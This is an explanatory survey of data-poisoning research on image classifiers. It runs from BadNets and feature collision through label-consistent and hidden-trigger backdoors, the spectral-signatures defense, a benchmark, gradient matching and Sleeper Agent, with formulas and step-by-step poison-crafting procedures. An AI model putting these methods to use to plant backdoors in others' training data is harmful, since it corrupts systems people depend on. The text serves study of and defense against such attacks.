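# Clean-label and hidden-trigger data poisoning

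## From mislabeled backdoors to the first clean-label attack on deep networks, 2017 to 2018

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples, called poisons, to change how the trained model behaves. The attack is possible because few developers make all their own training data. They scrape images from the web, keep the emails and files that users send in, and download datasets that strangers assembled, and nobody checks every item. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. These early attacks degraded the whole system's performance, which an owner who monitors accuracy will usually notice.

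Two narrower kinds of attack are harder to spot because they barely change accuracy on ordinary test data. In a backdoor attack, the model gives the attacker's planted answer when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. A triggerless targeted attack makes the model misclassify a specific test input, called the target input, which the attacker does not modify.

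Either kind may use correct or incorrect labels. An attack is clean-label, or label-consistent, if every poisoned example looks correctly labeled to a person, even if the attacker has altered its content. NIST defines the clean-label setting as one in which the attacker cannot set the labels. Malware detection is a natural example, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus engines decide whether it counts as malicious.

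### Feature space, and what retraining changes

An image classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The first layer takes in the image's pixel values. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of features, which contains 2,048 numbers in InceptionV3, a widely used network. Researchers think of this list as a position in feature space, where images with similar features lie close together even if their pixels are very different. The final layer weights the features to pick a class. When there are two classes, a flat boundary separates them in feature space.

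Training a large network is expensive, so developers often use transfer learning, in which they take a network that somebody else has trained and retrain only its last layer or layers for their own task. The earlier layers stay frozen, so images keep their positions in feature space and only the decision boundary moves. In end-to-end training, every layer changes, so their positions change too. From-scratch training is end-to-end training that starts from random weights. A poison that works in one of these settings can fail completely in another.

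### Backdoors with wrong labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoor of this kind. The attacker is either a cloud service that trains a network for a customer or someone who uploaded a pretrained network that the customer downloads. The attacker copies some training images, stamps a trigger on the copies, changes their labels to the class the attacker wants predicted, and trains the network on the mixture. The network learns to recognize ordinary images and to associate the trigger with that class.

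A single bright pixel in the corner of the image worked as a trigger on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger a label other than the attacker's. They then trained a detector for US road signs on data that included stop signs relabeled as speed limits, each with a trigger the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower). The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits, while its accuracy on clean signs averaged 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained only on clean data. When they put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

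Validation does not reveal such a backdoor because the customer's test images lack the trigger. Further training does not necessarily remove it either. When the team took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might, accuracy was 74.9% on signs without the trigger and 61.6% on signs with it.

This attacker can use wrong labels freely, because the customer never sees the poisoned training set. Wrong labels become a risk when the attacker can only add examples to a dataset that someone else maintains, and who may notice them. A picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is obviously mislabeled, with or without a sticker. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such poisons can be found. They planted 100 of them among 50,000 training images, trained a plain classifier on 1,024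 clean examples, and used it to rank the 50,000 images by how badly each label fitted its image. A person who checked the 300 worst matches would find about 20 of the poisons.

Other researchers were already studying attackers who only supply data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning (2017)* reported success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned examples. But like every backdoor, its attack needed the trigger on the input at test time, so it cannot be used when the attacker is unable to alter the input.

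An attacker who controls labels can easily make a network misclassify a single target input by adding that input to the training set a few times under the wrong label. The network then memorizes the wrong label. NIST notes that researchers therefore study targeted poisoning mostly in the clean-label setting, where the problem is not trivial.

### Correct labels, one altered image

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, mainly wanted a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates, without retraining, how a prediction would shift if one training example changed slightly. An attacker can use it in reverse to find the change to a training example that would produce a desired shift.

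In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017), Koh and Liang took an InceptionV3 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, froze all but the top layer, and trained that layer on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they made an imperceptible change to one training image, kept its label, and retrained. This changed the predicted class of 335 test images (57%). Altering two training images per test image changed 77% of the predictions, and altering ten changed all but one.

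Koh and Liang also observed that the altered images had moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the center of its class when measured in pixels, but by about as much as that average distance when measured in feature space. They saw this as a possible way to detect the attack. This side observation matters more for what came next, because an attacker could also pick a spot in feature space from the start and push a poison toward it.

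*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack called StingRay. It starts with correctly labeled images that are already near the target input in feature space and alters them to bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it succeeded for 70 of 100 target inputs, using 16 poisons on average, against a network whose layers all kept training. However, the setup favored the attacker. The attacker's chosen class was always the one the classifier ranked second for the target input, and poisons made up at least an eighth of each batch, the small group of images on which a network trains at one step.

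They also checked their labels independently, which is rare in this literature, by submitting altered Android apps to VirusTotal, a service that pools antivirus engines. Of 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal rated benign, it still rated 89% benign.

### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), which shares two authors with StingRay, presented the attack that gave clean-label poisoning its name in deep learning. The attacker is assumed to know the victim's network, including its weights, but not to have seen the training data. The attacker can add a few images but cannot control their labels or alter the target input. Knowing the weights is a strong assumption, which Shafahi and colleagues defend by pointing out that many developers build on the same few public networks. As an example, they imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's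 message. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's email but can send its own emails to people whose mail is used to train the filter.

To make a poison, the attacker picks a base image from the attacker's class and solves

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where

- x is the candidate image, whose pixels the attacker may change, and p is the x that makes the sum smallest, the finished poison;
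- t is the target input and b is the base image;
- f(x) is the position of x in feature space, so the first term is the squared distance between candidate and target there;
- ‖x − b‖² is the squared distance between candidate and base in pixels;
- β sets how much the second term counts. A larger β keeps the poison looking more like the base image.

A solution might look like a frog but sit next to an airplane in feature space, which is why the method is called "feature collision". Such images exist because f is highly nonlinear, and small changes spread over many pixels can add up to a large move in feature space. A person correctly labels the image "frog". During retraining, the network must learn to place this frog on the frog side of the boundary, and it may place the nearby airplane there too. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets (2019)* states that, for the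 attack to succeed, the target input must be closer to the poison after training than the poison is to the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues solve the problem by starting from the base image and alternating two steps. The forward step changes the pixels in whatever direction most reduces the feature distance to the target:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇ₓ‖f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(t)‖²

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and λ is the step size. The backward step then pulls the result part of the way back to the base image:

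xᵢ = (x̂ᵢ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

If a pixel's value is 100 in the base image and 120 after the forward step, then with λβ = 0.25 the backward step gives (120 + 0.25 × 100) / 1.25 = 145 / 1.25 = 116. This reduces the pixel's distance from its base value from 20 to 16. Each backward step divides that distance by 1 + λβ, so a change persists only if the forward steps keep restoring it, which they do where it helps the collision most.

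### One poison per target

For transfer learning, the team repeated Koh and Liang's task of telling dogs from fish, using InceptionV3 with every layer frozen except the last. The training set had 900 images of each class. After removing test images that also appeared in the training data, they had 1,099 left, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish. They used each of these once as the target, making one poison image for it, adding that image to the 1,800 training images and retraining the last layer from random weights.

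All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Overall test accuracy was 99.5% without poison and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at most, so an owner watching accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of the perfect score to the task. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit to 1,801 examples. With more weights than examples, it can fit every training image exactly unless two are duplicates, so the poison is sure to get its label however unusual its position. They add that the attack should not be expected to reach 100% in transfer learning generally. A further test with cats as a third class also gave 100%, on 100 target inputs, but this is weak evidence that the result generalizes, because the third class adds another 2,048 weights and only 900 images, which leaves the layer even freer to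 fit the poison. Koh and Liang had already predicted that their own attack would get harder as the number of training examples grew.

The 100% is hard to compare with Koh and Liang's 57% because the two attacks limited changes to the image differently. Shafahi and colleagues' main experiment penalizes the total squared change but sets no hard limit on the change to any pixel. In a supplementary test, they capped that change at 2 on the 0-to-255 scale and still report 100%. They describe this cap as Koh and Liang's, but Koh and Liang describe a stricter one, under which the altered image had to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original.

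### When every layer retrains

With a frozen feature extractor, the poison stays where the attacker put it in feature space, so *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, calls feature collision well suited to transfer learning. Under end-to-end training, the poison may not stay there. To study this case, Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a much smaller network, a cut-down version of AlexNet. They started from pretrained weights and trained the whole network for ten more passes through the data with the poisons mixed in. They did not test training from scratch, where feature collision fails according to *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020).

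A single poisoned frog image aimed at an airplane image failed when the network's early layers were also retrained. The two images overlapped in feature space before retraining, as intended, but afterwards each was back with its own class and the decision boundary had not moved. The poison had landed near the airplane by exploiting small flaws in the early layers, which detect simple shapes and textures. Training on the poison with its correct label fixed those flaws.

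The remedy has two parts. The attacker first lays a faint copy of the target input over each base image, a watermark:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

With an opacity γ of 30%, a pixel that is 100 in the base image and 200 in the target becomes 130. The poison and target now share visual content, so the early layers cannot as easily learn to tell them apart. The attacker then makes about 50 poisons, each from a different base image. To classify the target input correctly, the network would have to learn features that separate it from all 50 poisons at once. It often fails to do so, and when training moves the poisons back into the attacker's class, the target input moves with them.

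With 50 poisons, the network misclassified randomly chosen birds as dogs in about 60% of trials and randomly chosen airplanes as frogs in 53%. The rate for airplanes rose to 70% when the targets were the 50 that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence. Such outliers lie far from the rest of their class, so they are plausibly easier to push into another one. But the 60% and 53% figures come from only 30 trials each. Given sampling error, the 60% could be anything from the low forties to the high seventies, and the 17-point gap between outliers and random airplanes could be due to chance.

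In a follow-up test on one airplane image, the attack failed when any one of the watermark, the variety of base images or the feature collision was left out. Reusing a single base image for all the poisons did not help the attacker because it amounts to adversarial training, a standard defense in which a network trains on many disturbed versions of an image and learns to ignore the disturbance.

The watermark makes "clean-label" a less accurate term. On CIFAR-10's small images, Shafahi and colleagues judged a 30% overlay often hard to recognize and a 50% overlay noticeable, and they concede that the frog images overlaid with airplanes did not always look clean. They argue in defense that a labeler does not know the target input and will not see the poisons side by side. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues later judged the poisons' appearance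 more harshly and found that the attack succeeded less often under more usual training conditions.

### Two mechanisms, and a request from the reviewers

The team also measured how far retraining rotated the decision boundary. In transfer learning, one poison rotated it by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data. In end-to-end training, 50 poisons rotated it by a fraction of a degree, even when the attack succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that poisoning works in two ways. When only the last layer can change, the boundary rotates to include the target input, whereas when all layers can change, the boundary barely moves and the target input crosses it.

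The first half follows almost directly from the setup, since only the boundary can move when the features are frozen. The second half is a real finding about one small network. The experiments are a weak comparison of the two kinds of training, a problem raised in the reviews of *Poison Frogs!* (2018), which the machine learning conference NeurIPS published alongside the paper. The second reviewer called the claims about the comparison "too speculative", because the transfer-learning test used one network and dataset and the end-to-end test used another. Running both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 would have settled whether the difference came from the training or from the change in network and dataset. The same reviewer thought the method very close to StingRay, and considered StingRay's poison-heavy batches a flaw in its evaluation rather than in the attack. The third reviewer wanted to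 see the attack work without knowledge of the victim's network.

The first reviewer found the work original but asked whether the attack depended on the model overfitting its training data, and why angles would be very meaningful in such a high-dimensional space. After the team replied, this reviewer still wanted the claims about transfer learning toned down or backed with more evidence. The revised paper includes the three-class test that the reviewers had found missing, and still calls poisoning attacks on transfer learning "extremely effective".

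## Backdoors with correct labels and with hidden triggers, 2018 to 2019

A feature-collision attack makes a model misclassify one chosen input, whereas a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. The backdoors of 2017 relied on mislabeled training examples, which even a crude filter can expose. Turner and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore asked whether a backdoor can work when every poisoned example is correctly labeled.

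### Why the simplest version fails

The obvious way to keep the labels correct is to put the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's class. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Their trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of test images from other classes that the network assigned to the attacker's class when the trigger was added. About 75 poisoned images had been enough with wrong labels, but with correct labels the attack did not work with fewer than 300. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

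A network tends not to learn a trigger when other features already predict the label. If a picture of an airplane is labeled "bird", only the trigger can explain the label, but if the picture shows a bird, the beak and feathers already explain it. Training also changes a network mainly in response to its errors. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error (or "loss") in classification, an example pushes up the score of its labeled class in proportion to one minus the probability that the network already gives that class. A bird picture that the network already classifies as a bird with probability 0.99 therefore pushes with a strength of 0.01, and one at 0.2 pushes with a strength of 0.8. Once the network has learned to recognize birds, an easy picture of a bird hardly affects it, with or without a trigger.

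### Making the images hard to classify

Turner and colleagues address this by distorting each base image before adding the trigger, so that its content no longer clearly indicates its label, while a person would still accept the label. They tried two kinds of distortion.

One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images. Moving gradually from one list to another changes one picture smoothly into another. To poison an image x₁ from the attacker's class, the attacker picks an image x₂ from a different class and finds the list that best reproduces each of them:

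zᵢ = argmin over z of ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂

The attacker then generates an image part of the way between the two:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

Here G is the GAN and τ sets how far the image moves toward the wrong class. At τ = 0 the result is the GAN's reconstruction of x₁, and at τ = 1 it is the reconstruction of x₂. Turner and colleagues print the two weights swapped, but their figures follow the convention used here. They chose τ = 0.2.

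The other kind is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a classifier err. Attackers normally apply one to an input of a finished model. Turner and colleagues applied it to training images instead:

x_adv = argmax over x′ of L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where

- x is the base image and y its correct label;
- θ is the set of weights of a classifier that the attacker has trained separately, and L is that classifier's loss;
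- ε is the largest change allowed, and p selects the way of measuring it.

The attacker cannot use the victim's network because it does not exist yet, but a perturbation that fools one network often fools others. In the main experiments, ε was 300, measured as straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this is equivalent to changing each one by about 5.4.

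Larger distortions made the attack more successful but the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 and ε = 300 because every image they inspected under those limits still matched its label. Because they judged their own images, this is weaker evidence of correct labels than the VirusTotal check that Suciu and colleagues ran on altered apps.

### How many poisons it takes

With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set) gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped noticeably only when the team poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger to recognize that class and misclassified its images when the trigger was missing.

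The GAN images worked less well, perhaps because they were blurry. A blurry image has no strong features of any class, so the model can classify it in training with only a weak link between trigger and label. That link then fails at test time, when the trigger has to override clear features of another class. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the trigger must already override them during training. Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise to the base images. A little noise usually strengthened the attack, while heavy noise wiped out the images' features and made the attack ineffective.

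These first results assume a conspicuous trigger and a victim who does not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images. Augmentation made the one-corner trigger almost useless, since a crop can cut it off and a flip moves it. Copying the pattern into all four corners solved this, and augmentation then increased the success rate. The team conjectures that augmentation makes the whole task harder, so the network relies more on the trigger.

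They also made the trigger fainter, by shifting pixel values up or down by as little as 16 instead of replacing them with black and white. For the dog class, 75 poisons were no longer enough with the fainter trigger, but 300 were. An attacker who does not need to hide the trigger at test time can still use it at full strength, which worked on nearly all images wherever the faint trigger worked on more than 20%. So the most realistic version of the attack, with a faint trigger and a victim who uses data augmentation, takes about 300 poisons, four times the number in the main result.

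All this assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and has similar data. Turner and colleagues also computed the perturbations on a different type of network, trained on images from another dataset. The attack was then weaker, but still far better than adding the trigger to unaltered images.

### Evidence for the hard-to-classify principle

To check that the network relied on the trigger, the team tracked its loss on 300 poisons throughout training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high to the end. Since only the trigger differed, this is strong evidence that the network had learned to classify the poisons by the trigger and not by their content.

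Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) later supported the principle in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* by choosing which images to poison rather than distorting them. They added a BadNets-style patch to correctly labeled images amounting to 1% of CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate was 37% when they picked the images at random, 72% when they picked images that a network had repeatedly got right and then wrong again during training, and 82% when they also considered which classes the network had confused those images with.

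A network can also learn a trigger without hard images. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added only a faint signal across each image. On handwritten digits the signal was a gradual brightening from left to right, which a network can easily detect against a plain dark background. The attack needed many poisoned images. For the four digits on which they report most fully, the success rate was between 69% and 91% when they poisoned 40% of the target class, and between 23% and 77% at 20%. Below 20% it fell quickly. The brightening did not work on photographs of traffic signs, so they used a wave pattern, which often had to be much stronger at test time than in training.

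A network will evidently learn a trigger from easily classified images if the trigger is distinctive enough. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived mathematically which faint pattern should stand out most from the smooth variation of natural images. The result was a checkerboard of single pixels. They added it to 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images of the attacker's target class, changing no pixel value by more than 10, and the attack succeeded on 96% of test images. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded on less than 1% under the same limits.

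### A trigger that never appears in the training data

All of these poisons contain the trigger, so a person who looks through the data may notice a recurring pattern. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, first posted in 2019, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) keep the trigger out of the training data. They assume the victim uses transfer learning with images from the web, some of which the attacker has planted. The attacker knows the pretrained network and wants the victim's model to assign images from a chosen source class to a target class whenever they carry the trigger, a small patch of random colors.

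The method adapts feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues' poisons matched one target input in feature space, whereas these match source-class images with the trigger pasted on:

minimize ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² over z, subject to |z − b| < 16 for every pixel value

where

- z is the poison and b the base image, which comes from the attacker's class;
- s̃ is an image from the source class with the trigger pasted on;
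- f gives an image's position in feature space.

If the attacker's class is "bee" and the source class is "lighter", a person sees a correctly labeled bee, but the last layer is trained on the label "bee" with features close to those of a lighter with the trigger. A mislabeled BadNets poison would provide nearly the same features and label, so the retrained layer learns much the same association.

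A poison made from a single triggered image might work only for that image, with the trigger in that position. To cover new images and positions, Saha and colleagues optimize many poisons together:

1. Take 100 base images as the initial poisons.
2. Draw 100 random source images and paste the trigger at a random position on each.
3. Pair every poison with a different triggered image, preferring those close to it in feature space.
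4. Adjust the poisons' pixels slightly to bring each poison closer to its partner, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit of 16.
5. Return to step 2 with new source images, for 5,000 rounds.

Step 3 takes the poisons one at a time and pairs each with the nearest triggered image that is still unpaired. An exact method could find the best overall pairing, but this shortcut is faster. Because no two poisons can share a partner, they must spread out over the region of feature space that triggered images occupy, rather than cluster around a few of those images. The partners change in every round, so no poison is fitted to just one picture or trigger position. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

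### Results and limits of the hidden trigger

The main test used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and AlexNet, an early image network, with only the last layer retrained. For each pair, the victim trained a two-class classifier on 800 clean images per class plus the poisons. The trigger covered less than 2% of the image. Without poisons, the classifier correctly identified 98.7% of source images carrying the trigger, so the patch alone did almost no harm. With 100 poisons this fell to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images only went from 99.3% to 98.2%. Poisons made the BadNets way, with the trigger visible and the labels wrong, brought it down to 42.4%. The two methods stayed close at other numbers of poisons:

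| Poisons added to 800 images | Accuracy on triggered images, hidden trigger | Accuracy on triggered images, BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 22.3% |

The attacker therefore loses very little by hiding the trigger in this setting. But the attack is weaker than the drop in accuracy from 98.7% to 43.7% suggests. With two classes, 43.7% accuracy means that the trigger worked on 56.3% of images, with poisons making up a ninth of the attacker's class. The result also depended heavily on the trigger's size. Halving the patch's side length left accuracy at 63.0%, and doubling it lowered accuracy to 11.8%, partly because a patch that big can cover the object.

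Like feature collision, the attack depends on the network's features not changing when the victim retrains it. To test this, Saha and colleagues made poisons using an earlier layer's features. Accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three from random weights. With three layers retrained, the trigger still worked on about a third of images, but the convolutional layers, which do most of the visual processing, remained frozen. Hidden triggers for networks trained from scratch came later, with an attack called Sleeper Agent.

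More classes also made the attack harder. In a 20-class model, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 69% for a single source class, but only 31% when the trigger had to work on images from all the other classes. In a 1,000-class model, 400 poisons gave 36% for a single source class. Raising that to 63% took 1,000 poisons, close to the roughly 1,300 genuine images in a typical ImageNet class.

### Spectral signatures

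If people cannot spot the poisons, a defender might look for them in feature space. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a defense that trains a network on the suspect data and then examines one class at a time. It subtracts the class's average features from the features of each image and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. Each image then receives an outlier score:

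scoreᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the image's position in feature space and R̄ is the average for its class. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and trains a new network on the rest.

The idea is that training makes a network amplify whatever helps it predict the label. A trigger on mislabeled images helps a great deal, so the poisons should end up in a cluster of their own. If that cluster is far enough from the clean images, the gap between them is the largest source of variation in the class, and v points along it. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated if

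‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/r

where the μ's are the two groups' average positions, r is the share of poisons, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 5% poisons, the averages must be about 11σ apart for the guarantee to hold. Fewer poisons need a wider gap, though the defense may still work when the guarantee does not apply.

Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures defense usually removed all or nearly all of the poisons from ordinary mislabeled backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. In the worst case they report, 57 of 250 poisons remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 2%.

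Saha and colleagues tested the defense on their hidden-trigger poisons and made detection easier by specifying which class was poisoned. In each of ten class pairs, that class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisons, and the defense removed 135 images. It removed no poisons in eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisons, so in most pairs the poisons were less extreme than clean images in the direction the defense examined. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the poisons not being well separated from the clean images. The frozen layers probably contribute, because a network that does not retrain its features cannot learn to amplify the trigger.

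Correct labels alone do not defeat the defense. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested it against label-consistent poisons like those of Turner and colleagues, which contain the trigger, in networks with all layers trained. With 5% poisons, accuracy on test images with the trigger was 42% without the defense and 86% with it, the same as on clean images. The defense did worse on mislabeled backdoors, even though it was designed for them. In three of four such tests, accuracy on triggered images remained at 31% or lower.

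Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no defense can work without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature. As an illustration, they paste hats onto correctly labeled cat pictures, and a hat on another object then pushes the network toward "cat". The spectral signatures defense assumes that poisons and clean images separate in feature space, but the hidden-trigger poisons mostly did not. In a 2019 master's thesis, *Exploring the landscape of backdoor attacks on deep neural network models*, Turner proposed a defense that does not have to find the poisons. It uses a loosened form of differentially private training, which limits how heavily a model can rely on features that occur in only a few examples. Turner reports that it protected against backdoors with a moderate loss of accuracy.

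## Realistic tests, stronger attacks and defenses for image classifiers, 2019 to 2026

By 2020, several clean-label attacks had high reported success rates, but each team had used its own networks, training procedures and numbers of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore published a common benchmark in 2021. They criticized feature collision, which one of them, Tom Goldstein, had helped invent as a co-author of *Poison Frogs!*

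### One test for four attacks

The team first recreated a setting from the original paper on each attack, but ran 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and images. Besides feature collision, label-consistent backdoors and hidden triggers, they included convex polytope, a 2019 attack that surrounds the target input with poisons in feature space. All four attacks worked in these familiar settings. The team then changed one condition at a time, with these success rates:

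| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Victim uses data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| No pixel value changes by more than 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Attacker does not know the architecture | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

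ResNet-18 is a widely used 18-layer network. The convex polytope test already used it, and the label-consistent test already assumed an unknown architecture, so their figures are the same as in the first row. The 19% comes from the paper's main text. The appendix gives 12% for convex polytope with the most common optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and 37% with the original optimizer.

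The label-consistent backdoor's fall to 1% looks worse than it is, because Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in only one corner, while Turner and colleagues put copies in all four to withstand augmentation. The other attacks' losses are harder to remedy. Flipping the target image from left to right cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of convex polytope to 40%. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a system to overlook a real car, because the attacker cannot know which photograph the system will see.

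Some of the "clean" poisons were also visibly distorted. One feature-collision poison made from a cat image was unrecognizable, and a convex polytope poison made from an airplane image was full of noise. The original feature-collision attack penalized large changes but set no hard limit on them, and convex polytope allowed each pixel value to change by up to 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The benchmark sets this per-pixel limit, the perturbation bound ε, at 8.

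Another criticism is that most papers state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held this at 1% and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of label-consistent backdoors rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack looks better therefore depends on the size of the dataset. A percentage of the whole dataset also does not show how much of one class the attacker must control. When the team searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who controls a tenth of one class controls only 0.01% of the data.

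In the benchmark's test of training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, none of the four attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time.

### Surrounding the target input

The convex polytope attack places the poisons so that the target input's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. Any flat boundary with all the poisons on one side then has the target on that side too. The attacker no longer needs a poison whose features exactly match the target's, which is hard to achieve in a network whose features are unknown. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* reports success rates above 50% against networks the attacker could not access, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

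The bullseye polytope attack (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives every poison the same weight, so that the target lies near the middle of the group rather than just inside its edge. In the benchmark's transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the network, against 33% for convex polytope. When the attacker did not know the network, the rates were 8.5% and 7%. For cases where the attacker does not know which photograph of an object will be classified, Aghakhani and colleagues made poisons from several pictures of the object. The attack then worked on about half of the held-back pictures of that object.

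Both methods still depend on features that the victim's training mostly preserves. Bullseye polytope succeeded in only 2% of the benchmark's trials against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch.

### Copying the target's gradient

From-scratch training offers no fixed feature space in which to place poisons, so the attacker has to influence the training process itself. At each training step, the victim computes a gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. If the target input were in the training data under the wrong label, its gradient would steadily push the network toward the attacker's answer. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, make correctly labeled poisons that push in nearly the same direction. Their method, gradient matching, minimizes

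B = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where

- g_target is the gradient that the target input would produce with the attacker's label;
- g_poison is the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their correct labels;
- the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

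In a network with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, so B would be 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Halving either gradient would not change B. The method ignores length because gradients vary too much in length during training for any set of poisons to match them throughout.

The attacker computes both gradients on one network already trained on clean data, and adjusts the poisons' pixels over 250 steps, keeping each change within ε. At every step, the attacker also crops and flips the poisons at random, as the victim will. On CIFAR-10, poisons made without this augmentation succeeded every time against a victim who did not use augmentation, but only 33% of the time against one who did. Poisons made with it succeeded 91% of the time against a victim who used augmentation.

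Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the victim's steps are small enough, each step also lowers the loss on the attacker's wrong answer. The proof does not guarantee that the gradients will stay aligned, because the attacker works with one set of weights while the victim's weights change during training. But when the team trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout, whereas on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

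In their main result, on ImageNet, they altered 0.05% of the training images, with ε at 8, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the altered data misclassified the target input 80% of the time. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of the victim's training, would have needed more than 500 days.

The poisons are only 0.05% of the data, but they all come from the attacker's class. With 1,000 classes, that is about half of an average class, five times the share that Schwarzschild and colleagues doubted an attacker could control. Gradient matching is still a clear advance. In the benchmark's from-scratch test on CIFAR-10, its success rate averaged 26% over three architectures, while no other attack exceeded 3%. Its rate ranged from 45% on the architecture that the attacker had used to 8% on the least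 similar one.

### Hidden triggers in networks trained from scratch

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to hidden triggers. It replaced the single target input with many training images from the source class, pasted the trigger on each, and matched the average gradient they would produce under the attacker's label.

This alone gave a success rate of 34% on CIFAR-10. Two additions raised it to 85%, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε at 16. First, the attacker poisons the images that produce the largest gradients, since these have the most influence on training. Second, the attacker pauses four times to retrain the stand-in network on the unfinished poisons, because the victim's network will also learn from poisoned data. In a separate comparison across three architectures, Sleeper Agent averaged 80%, compared with 4% for Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger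 attack.

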